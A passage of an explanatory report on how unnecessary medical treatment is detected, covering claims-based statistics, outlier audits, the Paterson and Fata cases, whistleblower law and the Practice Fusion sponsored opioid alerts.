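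Records from VA hospitals add to the doubt about recorded symptoms. In *Appropriateness of Percutaneous Coronary Interventions in Patients With Stable Coronary Artery Disease*, Hess, Kini and colleagues (2020) rated 10.4% of 2,611 elective VA procedures from 2013 to 2015 as rarely appropriate, the newer term for inappropriate. That is close to the registry's 13.3%. But they rated only 29.8% as clearly appropriate, compared with 53.6% of the registry's non-acute procedures in 2014. VA doctors may have had less reason to record severe symptoms, but differences in the patients or in how researchers applied the criteria could also explain the gap.

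### The Lown Institute's stent estimate

The Lown Institute has estimated stent overuse from Medicare claims, without clinical forms. In 2023, its *Unnecessary coronary stents cost Medicare as much as $800 million per year* estimated that more than 229,000 stent procedures between 2019 and 2021 were overuse, over a fifth of those examined.

The analysis counted a stent or balloon procedure as overuse if a doctor had diagnosed the patient with heart disease at least six months earlier. It excluded patients who, in the previous two weeks, had visited an emergency department or been diagnosed with a heart attack or unstable angina. The cost estimate of $2.44 billion is the number of overuse procedures multiplied by a standard price of $10,615. Among hospitals with above-average volume, overuse ranged from about 1% at one in Mississippi to 53% at one in Texas.

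Cardiologists objected to the Lown Institute's definition of stent overuse. Becker's Hospital Review's *Cardiologists question Lown Institute report on coronary stent overuse* quotes George Dangas, president of the Society for Cardiovascular Angiography and Interventions, who called it an "invented, new definition of overuse". Wayne Batchelor of the American College of Cardiology said it covered any stent placed outside an emergency. The institute replied that it had published its method, which drew partly on earlier research into low-value care.

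The share of procedures counted as unnecessary depends heavily on the definition. In the registry, 7,921 of 456,507 procedures in 2014 were rated inappropriate, or 1.7%, less than a tenth of the institute's figure. But 13% of procedures were classed as non-acute and another 5% couldn't be classified, which together come fairly close to the institute's one in five. The years and patients differ, but the share of stable patients seems roughly similar in the two sources, which differ on how many of those patients should have had a stent.

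The institute relies on trials in which stents did not reduce deaths among stable patients compared with drugs. But a patient whose chest pain persists on two drugs may reasonably want a stent for relief, and the claims don't show whether the drugs worked. The estimate is therefore more useful for choosing which hospitals to examine than for counting unnecessary stents. Like the back-surgery figure, it also misses cases hidden by a false diagnosis.

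### Searching claims with machine learning

The Lown Institute had to define overuse before counting it. In *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Explainable Health Care Fraud Detection* (2022), Shekhar, Leder-Luis and Akoglu instead looked for any billing pattern that was unusual and expensive. "Unsupervised" means they did not train the software on known fraudsters. They used 11.2 million hospital claims that Medicare received in 2017, and ranked hospitals rather than individual clinicians.

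They combined three detectors. The first estimates what each patient should cost from five years of medical history and the patient's location, then attributes unexplained costs to the hospitals the patient used:

cost = amount expected from history and location + Σ(αⱼ × stays at hospital j) + error

Here αⱼ is the extra cost per stay at hospital *j*, and a high value raises suspicion about the hospital. The researchers left out diagnosis codes from the year of treatment because the hospital chooses those codes and might inflate them.

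The second detector looks for unusual use of diagnosis and procedure codes. There are more than 40,000 codes, and a hospital that cheats may misuse only a few, so five algorithms search small groups of codes instead of comparing hospitals on all of them at once.

The third compares a hospital with others that treat similar patients or provide similar services. Medicare pays a fixed amount per stay for each billing group, so a hospital that puts more patients in expensive groups receives more. Suppose a hospital puts 30% of its stays in a $20,000 group and the rest in a $10,000 group, while its peers put 20% in the expensive one. The hospital averages $13,000 a stay and its peers average $12,000, so its excess is $1,000 a stay.

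The detectors produce eight rankings, which the researchers merged by a voting method used in some elections. They checked the result against thousands of U.S. Department of Justice press releases. The department had named about 5% of all hospitals but 21 (42%) of the 50 ranked highest, about eight times the rate expected from choosing at random. The other 29 aren't necessarily innocent, because prosecutors don't find or pursue every case.

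This is good evidence that the ranking can help investigators decide where to look. It is weaker evidence about unnecessary treatment, because a press release may concern kickbacks or inflated bills for treatment that patients needed. Prosecutors may also focus more on large, expensive hospitals, which would make a ranking based partly on expense look more accurate than it is. The peer comparison alone did about as well as ranking hospitals by their average bill.

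The Cleveland Clinic ranked highest, with an estimated excess of $29,844 per stay. It had settled with the department in 2015, and a health system it had acquired settled in 2021, but the reasons for those settlements did not match what the software flagged as unusual. The code that contributed most to the clinic's unusual coding score was for follow-up after a severe allergic reaction, which does little to suggest unnecessary surgery. Shekhar and colleagues say their data are not evidence of fraud by the clinic. They also argue that specialist care doesn't explain the result, because the most similar hospitals are also prestigious specialist centres.

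For individual practitioners, a hospital's score is a blunt tool. One surgeon who overtreats among several hundred honest doctors may barely change it.

### The inspector general's 139 doctors

Federal auditors used simpler statistics on individual doctors in HHS OIG's *Utilization Trends and Medicare Part B Billing for Office-Based Peripheral Vascular Procedures* (2026). HHS OIG is the inspector general's office of the federal health department. It examined 2023 claims from 2,069 physicians who opened narrowed leg arteries in their own offices, where Medicare pays physicians more than it does for the same work in a hospital. Guidelines recommend trying drugs, exercise and quitting smoking first in early disease. The auditors flagged 139 physicians on one or more of four measures:

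| Measure | Physicians flagged | Flagged physicians | All others, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a procedure in a tibial (lower-leg) artery | 82 | at least 95% | 57% |
| Procedures per patient | 43 | 5.7 on average | 2.3 |
| Sessions that used a plaque-cutting device in both thigh and lower-leg arteries | 26 | 84% on average | 27% |
| Patients with early-stage disease | 38 | at least 94% | 21% |

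The auditors set thresholds for three measures at or above Tukey limits. The usual upper limit is the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. For example, if those percentiles were 1.5 and 2.9 procedures per patient, the limit would be 2.9 + 1.5 × 1.4, or 5.0.

Unlike the limits on a funnel plot, this limit does not widen for doctors with few patients. The auditors left out physicians with fewer than 20 paid claim lines, but a physician with nine patients could still be included. With a true tibial rate of 57%, such a physician would have a 0.6% chance of treating a tibial artery in all nine. Even if all 2,069 physicians had only nine patients each, chance would flag only about 13 on this measure, so chance can't explain most of the 82.

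The flagged claims came to $105 million, 19% of what Medicare paid physicians for these office procedures. Twenty-six physicians accounted for 61% of the flagged amount. ProPublica reports that these 26 treated more than four times the average number of Medicare patients, so their large totals partly reflect how many patients they saw.

Five medical societies replied in SCAI's *Joint Statement of Vascular and Interventional Medical Societies* (2026). They said that guidelines strongly recommend prompt tibial procedures for patients at risk of losing a leg, so a doctor who specialises in saving limbs could be an outlier while treating patients appropriately. They added that such patients may look like early-stage cases if their severe disease is recorded on a hospital or wound-care claim that the auditors did not analyse. But they also supported scrutiny of outliers whose figures can't be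 explained by the kind of patients they treat.

The objection is strong against the tibial measure, which doesn't separate patients at risk of amputation from others. It is weaker for a doctor whose patients are almost all early-stage, unless nearly all of them have a more serious diagnosis elsewhere. Reviewers could settle this by reading the patients' files. HHS OIG had not read any, and said its measures did not confirm abuse or fraud by any particular physician.

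CMS agreed to review the flagged physicians and consider how to monitor these bills. Its record since 2019 is modest. The agency and its contractors had carried out 46 reviews to check claims and educate doctors, 11 of which recovered about $350,000 in total. Their 44 completed investigations found overpayments to 15 providers. CMS also credits its wider efforts against improper payments with saving Medicare an estimated $26.3 billion in fiscal year 2024, but that figure covers far more than unnecessary treatment.

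A trade commentary in Medical Economics (2026) reports that, shortly after the auditors published their findings, a vascular practice agreed to pay more than $6.73 million to settle allegations of unnecessary procedures. The settlement does not show that the auditors' flags were accurate.

### When the peers overtreat too

The average tibial rate in the auditors' comparison was 57%, though they say the procedure should be rare. A doctor who used it unnecessarily in half of his patients would be below average. Any statistical limit based on peers has this weakness, because it treats their usual practice as correct. In Drogheda, for example, Michael Neary looked fairly ordinary beside his colleague Finian Lynch.

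Whole regions can differ in the same way. The Lown Institute's *More heart specialists, more low-value stents* describes a study of nearly 1,600 hospitals. Medicare patients had 2.6 low-value procedures per 1,000 people in areas with the fewest doctors who place stents, compared with 7.9 in areas with the most. Low-value procedures also made up a larger share of the total in areas with more of these doctors, even after the researchers adjusted for patients' health, so the difference probably isn't only because specialists settle where more people have heart disease. A cardiologist in an area with many specialists could do three times as many low-value procedures as one elsewhere and still match nearby doctors.

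Comparing doctors nationally helps detect overtreatment that is common in one area, unless the analyst's adjustments remove the difference between areas. The first detector that Shekhar and colleagues used adjusts for patients' location, partly because Medicare's rates vary by area. If all the hospitals in one area overtreat, the software may attribute some of their extra cost to location.

A national comparison still can't detect a habit the whole profession shares, as with the shoulder operation. Written criteria can reveal such a habit, because a panel may reject what most doctors do, but the result depends on whether the recorded symptoms and test results are true.

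### How a false diagnosis passes

Suppose cardiologists typically place stents in 40% of patients with severe narrowing and 5% of other patients. A cardiologist has 100 patients, 20 of them with severe narrowing, so the expected number of stents is 12 (8 for those 20 and 4 for the other 80). He places 30, 2.5 times the expected number. If he falsely records severe narrowing in another 50 patients, the expected number rises to 29.5 and his 30 stents look normal.

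| Patients recorded as severe | Expected stents | Actual stents | Actual ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, correctly | 12 | 30 | 2.5 |
| 70, of whom 50 falsely | 29.5 | 30 | 1.0 |

If a cardiologist records false diagnoses, adjusting for them protects him from detection. Using diagnoses from before the year of treatment makes this deception harder, especially if other doctors made them. It helps less when the cardiologist has treated the patient for years, because he may have written most of the history.

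An insurer that asks for clinical notes, as it does for prior authorization, may only receive a longer version of the same false account.

Careless falsification can leave a pattern in claims. One physician whom HHS OIG flagged received over $3 million in 2023. All of the physician's Medicare patients had early-stage disease, and the claims listed symptoms only in the left leg for 93% of them. The disease can narrow arteries in either leg, so the claims look more like a repeated code than a description of the patients, although a billing clerk could also have chosen the wrong code by mistake. A doctor who varied the leg in false claims would not produce this pattern.

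Publishing the thresholds also helps doctors avoid exceeding them. The commentary in Medical Economics advises physicians close to the inspector general's limits to act before auditors do and to make sure their records show that patients tried drugs and exercise first, advice that dishonest doctors can also follow.

A colleague may know things that the codes don't record. *Whistleblowers and Watchdogs*, from Healthicity, which sells compliance services, describes a North Carolina cardiologist who agreed to pay $5 million over allegedly unnecessary procedures to clear minor plaque from leg arteries. A whistleblower first brought the case to the government, which also alleged that the cardiologist had overstated how narrow the arteries were to justify the work. The settlement left both allegations unproven.

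## Complaints and warnings from patients and staff

Patients and staff, like the whistleblower in the North Carolina case, can notice things that claims databases don't record, such as what a surgeon tells a frightened patient, and can report them while the treatment is still going on. Whether a warning protects anyone depends on who receives it and whether that person reviews the patients' files.

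### What patients and staff can see

The *Report of the Independent Inquiry into the Issues raised by Paterson* (2020) draws on evidence from 211 of Ian Paterson's patients or their relatives. One woman described a letter in which Paterson told her family doctor that she had been worried about a lump and wanted it out. She said this was a lie, but an auditor would have read the letter as a record of her wishes. Another said Paterson had told her that she had pre-cancerous cells, but after his suspension the hospital told her that her notes did not mention any.

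According to one witness, theatre staff at a private hospital objected when Paterson did a thyroid operation, a type of surgery he did not do in the NHS, on a woman who had just broken her arm. They told the managing director, but Paterson threatened to sue her and she seems to have backed down. A junior doctor said Paterson had insisted that the junior operate alone while Paterson dealt with a problem at the private hospital. A former office worker said a nurse who worked with Paterson had told her to tear up between 20 and 50 sets of patients' notes.

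These accounts are good reasons to review some scans, although none of them shows that a particular operation was unnecessary. The hospital's statistics had given no such reason. A manager at Spire, which took over the private hospitals where Paterson worked in 2007, told the Paterson Inquiry that his infection rates, returns to theatre and complaints had all looked normal, which is unsurprising because many of his patients had not been ill.

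### From a warning to action

If a theatre nurse tells her manager that a surgeon removed a breast although the biopsy report said "benign", the manager should record the patient's name and the date and pass the warning to somebody who does not depend on the surgeon for income or promotion. That person has to establish whether the warning concerns the surgeon's manners, his skill or the need for the operation. The need for the operation can be judged only from the biopsy and the scan, although interviews may be enough to resolve a complaint about shouting.

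If the report does read "benign" and nothing else explains the surgery, the hospital should restrict the surgeon's work while it reviews more of his files. It should also look for earlier warnings and contact the other hospitals where he operates. Somebody should tell the nurse what happened, or she may assume nobody listened and keep quiet next time.

A staff member's disclosure in Dublin led to the audit of children's hip operations, whereas Chesapeake allegedly reprimanded the gynaecologist who spoke out about Perwaiz. Paterson's NHS employer investigated him several times but let him keep operating.

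### Paterson's two kinds of harmful surgery

Paterson performed incomplete mastectomies, mainly on NHS patients. He left breast tissue behind, supposedly to preserve the women's cleavage, and often without telling them. Most of these women had cancer and needed surgery, so this was necessary treatment done badly. It increased the risk that their cancer would return.

Paterson performed unnecessary operations mainly on private patients. More than a fifth of the Spire patients who gave evidence to the Paterson Inquiry described having one, as did about a dozen NHS patients. These patients chose to come forward, so the figure is not an estimate of the share of his 4,077 surgical patients at Spire's hospitals who had unnecessary operations. In April 2017 a court convicted him of 17 counts of wounding with intent and three of unlawful wounding against ten private patients, nine women and one man.

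For years his NHS colleagues complained mostly about the incomplete mastectomies. Cancer specialists saw these women after surgery and could feel the tissue he had left. They usually had no reason to meet the healthy women whose harmless lumps he had removed privately.

### The warnings in the NHS

Good Hope Hospital, near Birmingham, suspended Paterson in 1996 after he exposed a patient to harm during an operation. He had to work under supervision before he could resume keyhole surgery. The trust that ran Solihull Hospital knew about this when it appointed him as a breast surgeon in 1998, according to Kennedy's *Review of the Response of Heart of England NHS Foundation Trust*, which the trust commissioned.

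In late 2003 an oncologist audited 100 patients, and the results raised doubts about Paterson's competence. The trust asked a senior clinician, Mark Wake, to investigate. In his January 2004 report, Wake made several recommendations about Paterson's surgery but mentioned the leftover tissue only in passing. Managers treated it as a report about improving the team's meetings, and Paterson kept operating as before for nearly four years.

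Those multidisciplinary team meetings could not settle whether Paterson had left breast tissue behind. When the oncologists said that a woman needed more tissue removed, he replied that he had taken all the breast tissue and only fat remained. The oncologists had examined her, but others at the meeting had not. One colleague told the Paterson Inquiry that Paterson repeated this so often that they believed it. An examination by a second surgeon, or a scan of the chest wall, would have been better evidence than either side's account.

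The oncologists worked around the surgeon. They sent some women back for more surgery and treated others on the correct assumption that they had not had a mastectomy. This probably helped those women, but it also let managers put off dealing with him. Kennedy is sympathetic to the oncologists but concludes that they should have gone to the General Medical Council once the trust had failed to act.

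Visiting reviewers raised concerns about the breast service in 2004, but a national review the next year described a harmonious team. Kennedy writes that "good news was preferred to true news" at the trust, where managers told the board about the 2005 review but not the 2004 one.

In 2007 a newly appointed surgeon began covering for Paterson, saw some of his patients and again reported concerns. The trust investigated through its disciplinary procedures, which it treated as confidential, so patients did not know their surgeon was under investigation and board members did not see the reports. In December six colleagues wrote to the chief executive, Mark Goldman. One of Paterson's colleagues told the Paterson Inquiry that Goldman had shown Paterson the letter, and that Paterson then berated the colleague behind a locked door.

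Paterson agreed at the end of 2007 to stop leaving tissue behind. Kennedy told the inquiry he thought Paterson had left tissue behind 42 more times. In 2008 Martin Lee, a surgeon from another trust, watched him perform five operations. Lee saw no deliberately incomplete mastectomies but thought Paterson worked too fast and took too little care over sterility. He did not know about the earlier reports because the trust had kept them from him. The observation was a weak test anyway, because surgeons have good reason to operate properly when someone is watching.

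The trust may have held back from suspending Paterson for fear of being sued. A colleague recalled Goldman saying that Paterson might sue if the trust could not prove harm, particularly if a suspension also cost him his private income. The Paterson Inquiry concluded that the trust could have stopped him in 2003 and should have done so in 2007.

### What the private hospitals knew

The director of one Spire hospital said neither the trust nor the consultants who worked for both organisations had passed on what they knew. A colleague who worked for both said they had assumed the trust was keeping Spire informed. Paterson was the only breast surgeon at Spire's Parkway hospital for some time, and several witnesses said team meetings there often consisted of him and his nurse. He denied this.

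Two family doctors told the Paterson Inquiry that they raised concerns with a Spire manager in 2008. They said he told them Paterson brought in too much money to suspend. The manager denied it, and the inquiry could not establish who was right. A group of pathologists said Paterson stopped sending them private work after they signed the 2007 letter.

In October 2011, months after the NHS trust had suspended Paterson, consultants at Spire met and listed what they had noticed. Some patients had normal scans, but Paterson's letters to their family doctors described serious abnormalities, and other patients had undergone unnecessary surgery. This evidence mattered most for the private patients, and anyone with the scans and letters could have checked it. A surgeon who later reviewed records for patients' legal claims said that one set of Paterson's notes was enough to show he was lying about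 the results.

### His suspension and the recalls

Mark Newbold became chief executive of the NHS trust in 2010. An oncologist who had raised concerns years earlier approached him in a hospital car park and offered to send him the old audit. Newbold also met women who had complained, and as a doctor he could tell that they needed to be seen again. The trust suspended Paterson in May 2011, and Spire suspended his right to practise later that year. The decisive change was that a new chief executive read the audit, which was by then more than seven years old.

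The trust had already tried a limited look-back review. In 2009 it recalled the 12 women it thought most at risk, then extended the recall to 37. Kennedy calls this "hopelessly flawed", because the records described every operation simply as a mastectomy, whether or not Paterson had left tissue behind. Three outside experts had told the trust that it could not identify the affected women from their notes. Managers also consulted Paterson about which patients to choose. From July 2011 the trust began recalling all his mastectomy patients at Solihull, and in 2012 it added the groups it had left out.

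Spire also started with mastectomy patients and did not recall patients over possible unnecessary surgery until late 2012. It had trouble finding them because Paterson had recorded many procedures under the wrong code. Independent surgeons then compared his notes with the test results. More than 30 Spire patients told the Paterson Inquiry that they first learned at a recall appointment that their surgery had been unnecessary. One was told that she had never had breast cancer.

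Almost a third of the people who gave evidence had never heard from either organisation about a recall. Some had moved house, while others had received NHS care in a private hospital, and each organisation considered them the other's responsibility.

### Recommendations and inquests

The Paterson Inquiry made 15 recommendations. One would give patients time to reflect before consenting. Another would have consultants write to the patient in plain language and send a copy to her family doctor, instead of writing to the doctor and copying in the patient. This would cost little and could expose some false statements, because a patient who reads that she "insisted" on surgery can object. But if the surgeon repeats in the letter a lie told in the clinic, she will also need the biopsy report to detect it.

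The government responded to the inquiry in December 2021 with a plan of 40 actions, according to UK Parliament's *Health Update* (2022). It says it accepted most of the recommendations. Progress on compensation has been slow. Many private doctors rely on medical defence organisations, which can choose whether to pay a claim, and Paterson's organisation withdrew his cover. About 750 private patients sued and eventually shared a fund of about £37 million, most of it from Spire. The inquiry called for new regulation and a nationwide safety net. A ministerial statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 7th March 2024* (2024) presented a code of practice for defence organisations as one option. The organisations launched the code in January 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 8th July 2025* (2025). It aims to make their cover more transparent but does not guarantee that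 patients will be paid.

A coroner is also examining whether Paterson's treatment contributed to his patients' deaths. Hearings on 62 deaths began in October 2024. *Inquests into deaths of breast surgeon Ian Paterson's patients to cost more* (Foster and Dinneny, 2025) reports that by the following May the hearings had stopped with one inquest complete, and that the expected cost had passed £6.5 million.

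2 Hare Court (2025), a barristers' chambers representing an oncologist at the inquests, explains the delay. Paterson's lawyers argued that the coroner's medical experts were biased, citing emails in which one of them called him a liar. The coroner found no bias and noted that the criminal trial had proved that Paterson lied, but decided that this expert should withdraw. He then paused the individual inquests to hear evidence on how much substandard treatment shortens the lives of women with breast cancer. At that point, nobody expected the first stage to finish before April 2026. BBC News' *New inquests open into jailed surgeon's patients* counts 65 inquests. The proceedings were continuing in March 2026, when Church Court Chambers' *Caroline Skeet and Emma Richards instructed in Ian Paterson inquests* (2026) announced the appointment of two more lawyers.

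Slow responses to warnings continued after Paterson's time. Staff or patients reportedly first raised concerns about breast surgery at County Durham and Darlington NHS Foundation Trust in 2015, but the trust's review of the whole service did not begin until April 2025. Mondaq's *County Durham Breast Cancer Failings* reports that by September 2026 the ongoing review had found some form of harm in 321 of about 539 cases. That figure includes delayed diagnoses as well as unnecessary mastectomies.

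### Farid Fata: two warnings, three years apart

Farid Fata, who owned a chain of cancer clinics near Detroit, pleaded guilty in 2014 to healthcare fraud, money laundering and a kickback conspiracy. In 2015 a federal judge sentenced him to 45 years in prison. Prosecutors identified 553 patients to whom he had given unnecessary chemotherapy or other infusions. Some had no cancer, and others were current or former cancer patients who received far more treatment than they needed.

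Angela Swantek, an experienced chemotherapy nurse, visited one of his clinics for a job interview in 2010. She saw staff giving drugs in ways she considered wrong and dangerous, left, and complained to the state. In 2011 the state told her it had found no violation.

In July 2013 Monica Flagg, a patient, broke her leg shortly after her first chemotherapy session. Fata had told her she had multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Soe Maunglay, another oncologist in the practice, was covering the hospital and read her file. He found no evidence of cancer. Maunglay told the practice manager, George Karadsheh, who reported this to federal investigators. They arrested Fata on 6 August.

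| | 2010 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | A nurse visiting for an interview | An oncologist in the practice |
| What they noticed | How staff gave the drugs | A patient on chemotherapy with no evidence of cancer |
| What they could examine | What happened in one room | The patient's tests and file |
| Who received the warning | The state's licensing authorities | Federal fraud investigators |
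| Result | Case closed in 2011 | Arrest within about five weeks |

Flagg's file probably made the biggest difference. Maunglay's discovery concerned whether treatment was indicated, and any other oncologist could check it against the same tests. Swantek's complaint was about technique, which an investigator could examine without asking whether the patients had cancer. Karadsheh could also tell investigators how the business worked and where to find its records.

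But the two complaints differed in who received them as well as in their evidence. Federal agents can search a clinic and seize its files, and they had a patient who was due for more chemotherapy. The state might also have acted on Flagg's file, or federal agents might have done little with Swantek's complaint. The state could still have got further with what it had. An expert witness had reported bad technique, which was reason enough to take ten patients' charts and ask an independent oncologist to confirm each diagnosis from the pathology.

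### Why complaint counts are weak evidence

A single complaint can be hard to interpret, so a regulator might look for doctors who receive many. Bismark, Spittal and colleagues (2013), in *Identification of doctors at risk of recurrent complaints*, studied 18,907 formal complaints against 11,148 Australian doctors over about 11 years. Three percent of the country's doctors accounted for 49% of the complaints, and 1% accounted for a quarter. After a third complaint, a doctor had a 57% chance of receiving another within two years.

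Part of this concentration is due to chance. If 18,907 complaints fell at random on 80,000 doctors, most doctors would get none, and the 3% with the most complaints would still receive nearly a quarter of the total. The real share was about twice that, so some doctors are more likely than others to attract complaints, partly because of their specialty and the number of patients they see.

The same group later built a scoring tool called PRONE, which predicts whether a doctor will receive another complaint within two years from the doctor's specialty, sex, number of previous complaints and time since the last one. Given one doctor who went on to receive a complaint and one who did not, the tool gives the first a higher risk score about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The score is useful for deciding which doctors to contact early, but it is much too inaccurate to justify a penalty.

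Complaints can also predict poor results. William Cooper and colleagues (2017) studied 32,125 operations by 817 American surgeons. Complications were about 14% more common among patients of the quarter of surgeons with the most complaints than among patients of the quarter with the fewest.

Neither finding shows that complaint counts can identify unnecessary treatment. Suppose a surgeon falsely tells 50 healthy women a year that they have cancer and operates on them. They recover and believe that he saved them, and perhaps one in 500 complains. A colleague operates on 50 women a year who have cancer. Some suffer a recurrence or die, and one patient or family in 50 complains. After ten years, the dishonest surgeon has one complaint and his colleague has ten.

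Several women who gave evidence to the Paterson Inquiry still credited Paterson with saving their lives, and one who had received an incomplete mastectomy called him a "brilliant surgeon". Most patients complained only after a recall letter or a news report gave them a reason to. Others kept quiet because they feared the hospital would treat them worse next time.

A hospital can learn more by reading complaints than by only counting them. If two patients independently say that the same surgeon told them a harmless lump was turning into cancer, the hospital should check both biopsies, even if two complaints is an ordinary number for a surgeon.

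### Paying and protecting whistleblowers

Karadsheh brought a case under the False Claims Act, an American law that lets a private person sue on the government's behalf when somebody has knowingly billed it falsely. The whistleblower files the suit in secret. The Department of Justice then has at least 60 days to investigate and decide whether to take over the case, and courts often extend this period to years. A defendant who loses owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

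The whistleblower normally receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the government joins the case, and 25% to 30% if the whistleblower wins or settles without the government. If the government joined a case that settled for $2 million, the whistleblower would normally receive $300,000 to $500,000. An employer who retaliates may have to give the whistleblower the job back and pay double the lost wages.

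Since 1999, British law has protected workers who disclose wrongdoing from dismissal and other retaliation, but it does not give them a share of any money recovered. The Paterson Inquiry found that many staff who had spoken up about Paterson were still afraid of the consequences, and that few clinicians knew about the "freedom to speak up guardians" whom NHS trusts had since appointed to help staff raise concerns.

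Whistleblowers filed 979 of these American suits in the 2024 fiscal year, and some evidence suggests that the suits change behaviour. Jetson Leder-Luis's *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* examines several successful Medicare cases. The settlements came to $1.9 billion, and he estimates that the cases reduced Medicare spending by about $18.9 billion over the following five years. He chose large, successful cases, so the average suit probably achieves much less. Much of the saving came from ending inflated bills rather than unnecessary treatment.

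A cardiac nurse and a billing consultant sued over implanted defibrillators, which shock the heart out of a dangerous rhythm. Medicare generally would not pay for one soon after a heart attack or bypass, because the heart might recover without it. By October 2015, settlements with 457 hospitals totaled more than $250 million. Nihar Desai and colleagues (2018) found that the share of implants outside Medicare's criteria fell across the country after the investigation became known, and fell further at the hospitals that settled. An implant outside the criteria can still suit a particular patient, so this is only indirect evidence that unnecessary treatment declined.

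The law covers only claims on federal money, so it would do little for private patients like Paterson's. The secrecy that helps investigators also keeps patients from knowing about the suit, so they may continue to see the doctor. Courts also disagree about when a medical opinion can be false. In *United States v. AseraCare* (2019), an appeals court held that a reasonable disagreement between doctors was not enough to show that an opinion was false.

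### Mistaken and malicious reports

Deliberately false complaints seem to be rare, although some accusers may have something to gain, such as a competitor who wants a surgeon's patients or a whistleblower who wants the reward. In a 2017 review for Australia's health practitioner regulator, Morris, Canaway and Bismark estimated that less than 1% of complaints were deliberately false, and judged unreported problems a much bigger concern. Their figure is uncertain because malice is hard to prove. Even one false complaint can seriously harm a doctor. American courts can order a whistleblower who brings a clearly frivolous suit to pay the defendant's legal costs.

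An accuser's motives are a poor guide to whether the accusation is true. Paterson told a patient that the accusations against him were a vendetta, and some people in Solihull believed that his colleagues were jealous. His colleagues could have been right about the mastectomies even if they were jealous. An anonymised review of a random sample of the surgeon's files would test the accusation regardless of the accuser's motives.

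Honest mistakes are probably more common, and incomplete records can cause them. In the Paterson inquests, the coroner's experts were concerned that Mrs Gould had not received chemotherapy after her mastectomy in 1998. NHS England then found further records showing that she had received both chemotherapy and radiotherapy. According to BBC News' *Patient not operated on by Paterson, inquest finds*, one of the experts concluded that her care had been "excellent" and that another surgeon had probably performed the operation.

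## Errors in automated recommendations and in human review of them

The unnecessary treatments described so far began with a clinician's decision, but software now recommends some diagnoses, prescriptions and treatments, with or without a clinician's approval. Hospitals mostly rely on clinicians to catch the software's mistakes. Like a surgeon's advice, an automated recommendation can be wrong because of an honest error or because somebody profits from it.

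### Alerts, drafts and actions

Some software only alerts a clinician. Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital records software, sells a model that estimates every 15 minutes how likely each patient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the estimate passes a set limit, the software alerts staff, who decide whether to order tests or antibiotics. Epic reported in August 2025 that 731 hospitals used the current version, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

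Other software drafts a decision for approval. K Health, an online clinic, uses a chatbot to interview patients and suggest diagnoses and treatments. A clinician reads the transcript and deals with the patient, and a physician must review the case before the clinic issues a prescription. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes this system and also Polaris, made by Hippocratic AI, which acts within set limits. Polaris talks to patients about relatively low-risk subjects, such as taking their medicines and recovering after a hospital stay. Medicare's WISeR programme similarly lets software approve a request for treatment but not refuse one.

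These designs fail differently when the clinician is busy. If a nurse ignores a sepsis alert, the alert leads to no treatment. If a doctor approves a draft without reading it, the patient gets whatever the software proposed. When software acts alone, nobody reviews the case before it acts. An alert can also work much like a draft. At Practice Fusion, a doctor could click a button in the alert to create a treatment plan.

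### Practice Fusion's pain alerts

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free records software and made money partly from drug companies that sponsored alerts in it. In March 2016 it signed a contract with an opioid manufacturer for alerts about pain. These details come mainly from the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Practice Fusion, Inc* (2020), the criminal charge filed with a settlement in which the company admitted the scheme.

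The manufacturer wanted doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, which release the drug slowly and carry a greater risk of overdose. It paid Practice Fusion $959,700 from the marketing budgets of its three brands. Practice Fusion's staff had estimated that the alerts could bring the manufacturer 2,777 more patients and up to $11.3 million in extra sales. They left this estimate out of the written proposal and explained it to the manufacturer in person.

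The software worked in three steps:

1. It prompted the doctor to record the patient's pain on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. If the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, it suggested a longer questionnaire about the pain.
3. If the patient scored 4 or more twice within four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire, it suggested a treatment plan and offered a menu of ten options.

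The neutral-looking menu was in alphabetical order and included physical therapy, ordinary painkillers and opioids, with extended-release opioids in brackets. But the label on the manufacturer's main product reserved it for severe, constant pain that other treatments could not control, and a patient with two scores of 4 might not have such pain. In March 2016 federal guidelines had also advised doctors to prefer non-opioid treatments for chronic pain, and to start with short-acting opioids if they prescribed any. A physician at each company read the guidelines but still approved the alerts, which a marketing employee with no expertise in treating pain had helped to design.

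The alerts appeared more than 230 million times between July 2016 and spring 2019. Doctors who received them prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who did not. Prosecutors concluded that the alerts caused tens of thousands of additional prescriptions, but the difference in prescribing rates can't show how many of the patients needed the drug.

The usual checks on individual doctors probably could not have found the problem either. If the alerts caused 50,000 extra prescriptions, or one for every 4,600 alerts, a doctor who saw 20 alerts a day would write about one extra prescription in a working year. A comparison with colleagues would not detect one extra prescription, and the patient's notes would contain a genuine pain score. Only someone with the records of thousands of doctors could have measured the effect, and the company that held those records had taken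 money to produce that effect.

In December 2016 Practice Fusion told the manufacturer that prescriptions were shifting towards extended-release opioids. It also reported that 39% of patients on these drugs had less pain afterwards, the lowest share for any treatment it compared. Patients with the worst pain may have been more likely to receive these drugs, so the comparison is not a fair test of them. A lawyer for the manufacturer considered pausing the alerts, but they continued. The companies later presented a symposium poster reporting that the share of treatment plans mentioning opioids had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%. The poster left out what doctors had prescribed, including the shift Practice Fusion had reported to the manufacturer.

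### How the scheme came out

Nothing in the alert showed doctors that a drug company had paid for it. A dermatologist who had used the software for five years told the Los Angeles Times that she had learned of the deal only that week (*In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors*, 2020).

Federal investigators in Vermont exposed it. Dorsey & Whitney's *$145 Million Settlement Shows the Depth of Government’s Effort* (2020) recounts that the US attorney there had already reached a $57.25 million settlement with another records company, Greenway Health, and had warned the rest of the industry to consider itself "on notice". The criminal charge does not explain what first led investigators to the pain alerts.

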